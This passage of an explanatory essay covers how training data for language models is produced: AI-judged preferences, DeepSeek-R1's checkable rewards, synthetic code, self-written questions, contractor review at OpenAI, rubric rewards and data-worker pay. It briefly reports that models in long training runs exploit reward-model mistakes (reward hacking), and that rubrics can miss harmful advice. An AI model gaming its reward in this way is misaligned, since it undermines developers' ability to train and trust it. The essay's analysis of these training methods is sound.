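L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

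Here d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when d equals log(q / (1 − q)), so a probability q of 70% gives a score gap of 0.85. A single human choice would record only that A won.

When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Anthropic therefore kept these labels between 40% and 60%, which limits the ideal gap between two answers' scores to 0.41.

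People still supplied the principles, all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. Crowdworkers judged the finished assistants more harmless than ones trained on human judgements of harm. But those human judgements were collected when raters rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while workers in the final test were told to prefer an explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. The method does make the instructions easier to change, because a developer can edit a principle and have the model judge everything again.

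Using a model as the judge doesn't remove human preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers put some of their own preferences into the principles they choose, and Anthropic admits that it chose these sixteen principles in a fairly ad hoc way. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI instead uses a model to extract the principles behind people's judgements.

Anthropic has since moved from short principles to a longer constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules. Such a document can shape more than a judge's choices. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments showed that it can also guide the rewriting of demonstrations or be the subject of synthetic training documents.

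### Answers a program can check

For some tasks, training needs neither human-written solutions nor raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a program scored each solution 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against a set of tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began.

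The training algorithm compares each solution's reward, r, with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, then, ignoring the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the problem adds nothing to training, so only problems the model solves some of the time are useful.

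R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though nobody had shown it how to reason. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks because it had found that, over long training runs, the model being trained exploits the reward model's mistakes.

But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek prepared a few thousand examples to start the training. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and software kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. Another model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked its work.

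The people were therefore teaching R1 a writing style more than mathematics. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to make the product pleasant to use, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that such examples keep reinforcement learning stable. R1 more often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

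Open-ended requests still needed judgement. DeepSeek had a model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. This left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to prevent a bias towards long answers. It used this model's reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

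### Human and synthetic data compared

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either human-written or model-written solutions to the same programming problems. The shares of test problems that the two versions solved at the first attempt were within 1 percentage point of each other. The model-written solutions came from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. This is good evidence that a strong model can replace human programmers in writing training solutions for a small one, but it doesn't show that the strong model could have learned to program without human code.

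Checking the solutions was harder to automate. Developers often keep a synthetic solution only if it passes tests that a model also wrote. When programmers reviewed such tests for 300 problems, they found only 21% correct and complete. Another 54% were correct but missed some cases. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts, so filtering had probably removed a lot of good code. Requiring a solution to pass more tests also removed more of the hard problems. The best results usually came from accepting solutions that passed 60–80% of the tests.

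Correctness still mattered. On the same problems, training on solutions that passed gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. Gureja and colleagues use the term "verification ceiling" to mean that synthetic data can be only as good as the checks used to select it.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained some models on comparisons made by people and others on comparisons made by a model, then had people judge the results. The table compares both kinds with a model trained only on demonstrations.

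| Measure | Model's preferences | People's preferences | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the demonstration-only model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful reply preferred to the demonstration-only model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In a direct comparison, summaries from models trained on human preferences and summaries from models trained on model-generated preferences each won half the time. Training on both kinds gave no improvement over human preferences alone. These results come from tasks used in 2023, and a model that can judge a summary of a Reddit post may not be able to judge specialist legal advice.

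*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. "Low-bias" overstates the case, since human raters share preferences for longer answers and answers that agree with them. The distinction is still useful when deciding which kind of feedback to buy, because asking more people reduces the effect of random mistakes, but asking the same model more questions won't remove its bias.

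Many developers therefore combine human and AI data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that use a small amount of good human data to correct a large number of biased AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified a set of preferences with the help of models and other tools, and a model then used that set as a guide to label many more.

### Five rounds of a model's own questions

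If models keep training on text from earlier models, unusual content can gradually disappear, a problem called model collapse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested whether models could improve by writing their own training questions. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new questions, and the researchers added them to the existing data and fine-tuned the original model again on all of it. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests.

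| Model | At the start | Human data only | With Self-Instruct questions | With targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

Adding questions written in the style of Self-Instruct made every model worse than training on the human data alone. Self-Instruct had helped GPT-3 a lot, but GPT-3 hardly followed instructions, while these models already did. A model that chooses its own questions also tends to practise what it can already do. Llama 3 8B improved at some kinds of school maths it was already good at, such as problems about money, and got worse at kinds it was weak at, such as algebra.

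The targeted method uses the model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak and requests questions about those skills. It then keeps the questions to which the model gives several different but plausible answers. One model kept improving slowly over nine rounds, but a stronger outside model, GPT-5 mini, checked the answers throughout. The experiment therefore supports letting models write their own questions more than letting them check their own answers.

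### What is the case for human data?

A person may know something the model doesn't, such as how a particular hospital hands patients over between shifts. Putting new facts into demonstrations can make a model invent others, but an expert can also use the knowledge to check answers. People can add variety too. Gureja and colleagues found that human solutions to programming problems covered a broader range of approaches, even though scores were similar.

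Human judgement is also valuable because it is independent of the model. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may overlook the same case twice. In Gureja and colleagues' study, agreement between junior and senior experts was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between the model's tests and the experts' was 0.07. A developer loses this independence if contractors secretly use a chatbot, as some have done.

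Large sets of human comparisons are expensive because they take many hours of paid reading, and raters often disagree. Writers may also be worse at the task than the model. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to what people can demonstrate and may keep it from finding better methods. R1-Zero's results support this for maths, where a program could identify a better solution. They are much weaker evidence about advice on a family dispute, because no program can identify better advice.

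It is hard to justify paying people to write routine answers that a model writes equally well. Their time is more useful where they know something the model doesn't, or where an independent check could catch its mistakes.

### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for 404 Media, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached. The contractors summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, a good answer should understand the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and sound natural and suitably warm. Contractors also check for sycophancy and train ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like.

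The second and third stages address two weaknesses of older comparisons. A written summary shows how the contractor understood the request, so a reviewer can spot a misreading. A critique can explain why one answer is better, which a bare ranking can't. But the contractor still can't ask the user what they meant. The documents don't show how much of the written critique OpenAI uses in training.

Using real prompts creates a privacy problem. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal information from conversations, but the company admits that sensitive details can get through. Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

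### From a rubric to a reward

Other companies hire professionals to teach models their own jobs. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Their work can include writing an ideal answer to a professional question and a rubric, a list of criteria for grading other answers.

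A rubric lets developers use reinforcement learning when no program can tell whether an answer is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give this formula:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Each criterion has a weight, wⱼ. A judge model decides whether the answer meets it, which makes cⱼ 1 or 0. The researchers used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. An invented rubric for the question about the sourdough starter could grade the two answers from the earlier comparison like this:

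| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Answer blaming bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the starter is probably alive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tells the user to feed it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Doesn't tell the user to discard it because of the smell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Explains that the starter is hungry | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Warns about mould or pink streaks | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Says how often to feed it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
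| Total | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0 |

The short answer's reward is 3.9/4.6, or 0.85. The trainer's demonstration, which includes the warning about mould, would get 1. Unlike a comparison, the rubric records what is missing from the better answer. But an answer that met all six criteria and then advised adding bleach would also get 1, because nobody thought to write a criterion against it.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They used about 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade, which had worked slightly better than adding up fixed weights.

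| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A model could write rubrics about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from. Without one, the score fell by almost 4 points. The expert's knowledge seems to matter more than who turns it into a rubric. The test also used rubrics, so it probably favoured the models trained on them.

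Developers can also use rubrics alongside automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in maths solutions that reach the right answer. It also covers a project in which training on expert-written rubrics improved how well models followed complex instructions, and the gains carried over to tests of agents.

### Pay and conditions

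Pay varies widely. A worker in Colombia earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. The report covers image labelling as well as chatbots, so the lowest rates may not apply to people who write or rank answers.

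Workers have sued Scale AI in the United States over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to disturbing material. Some had to talk to a chatbot about suicide or murder. Scale declined to comment on the cases, but said it warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task and pays at least the local minimum wage. The 800-member Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has been drafting a code of conduct for the companies that hand out this work.

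*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. Employers provided health insurance to 23%. The sample is small, and workers with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey.

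In the same survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. These conditions affect the data, because raters who lack time or knowledge are more likely to choose an answer for its length or confident tone.
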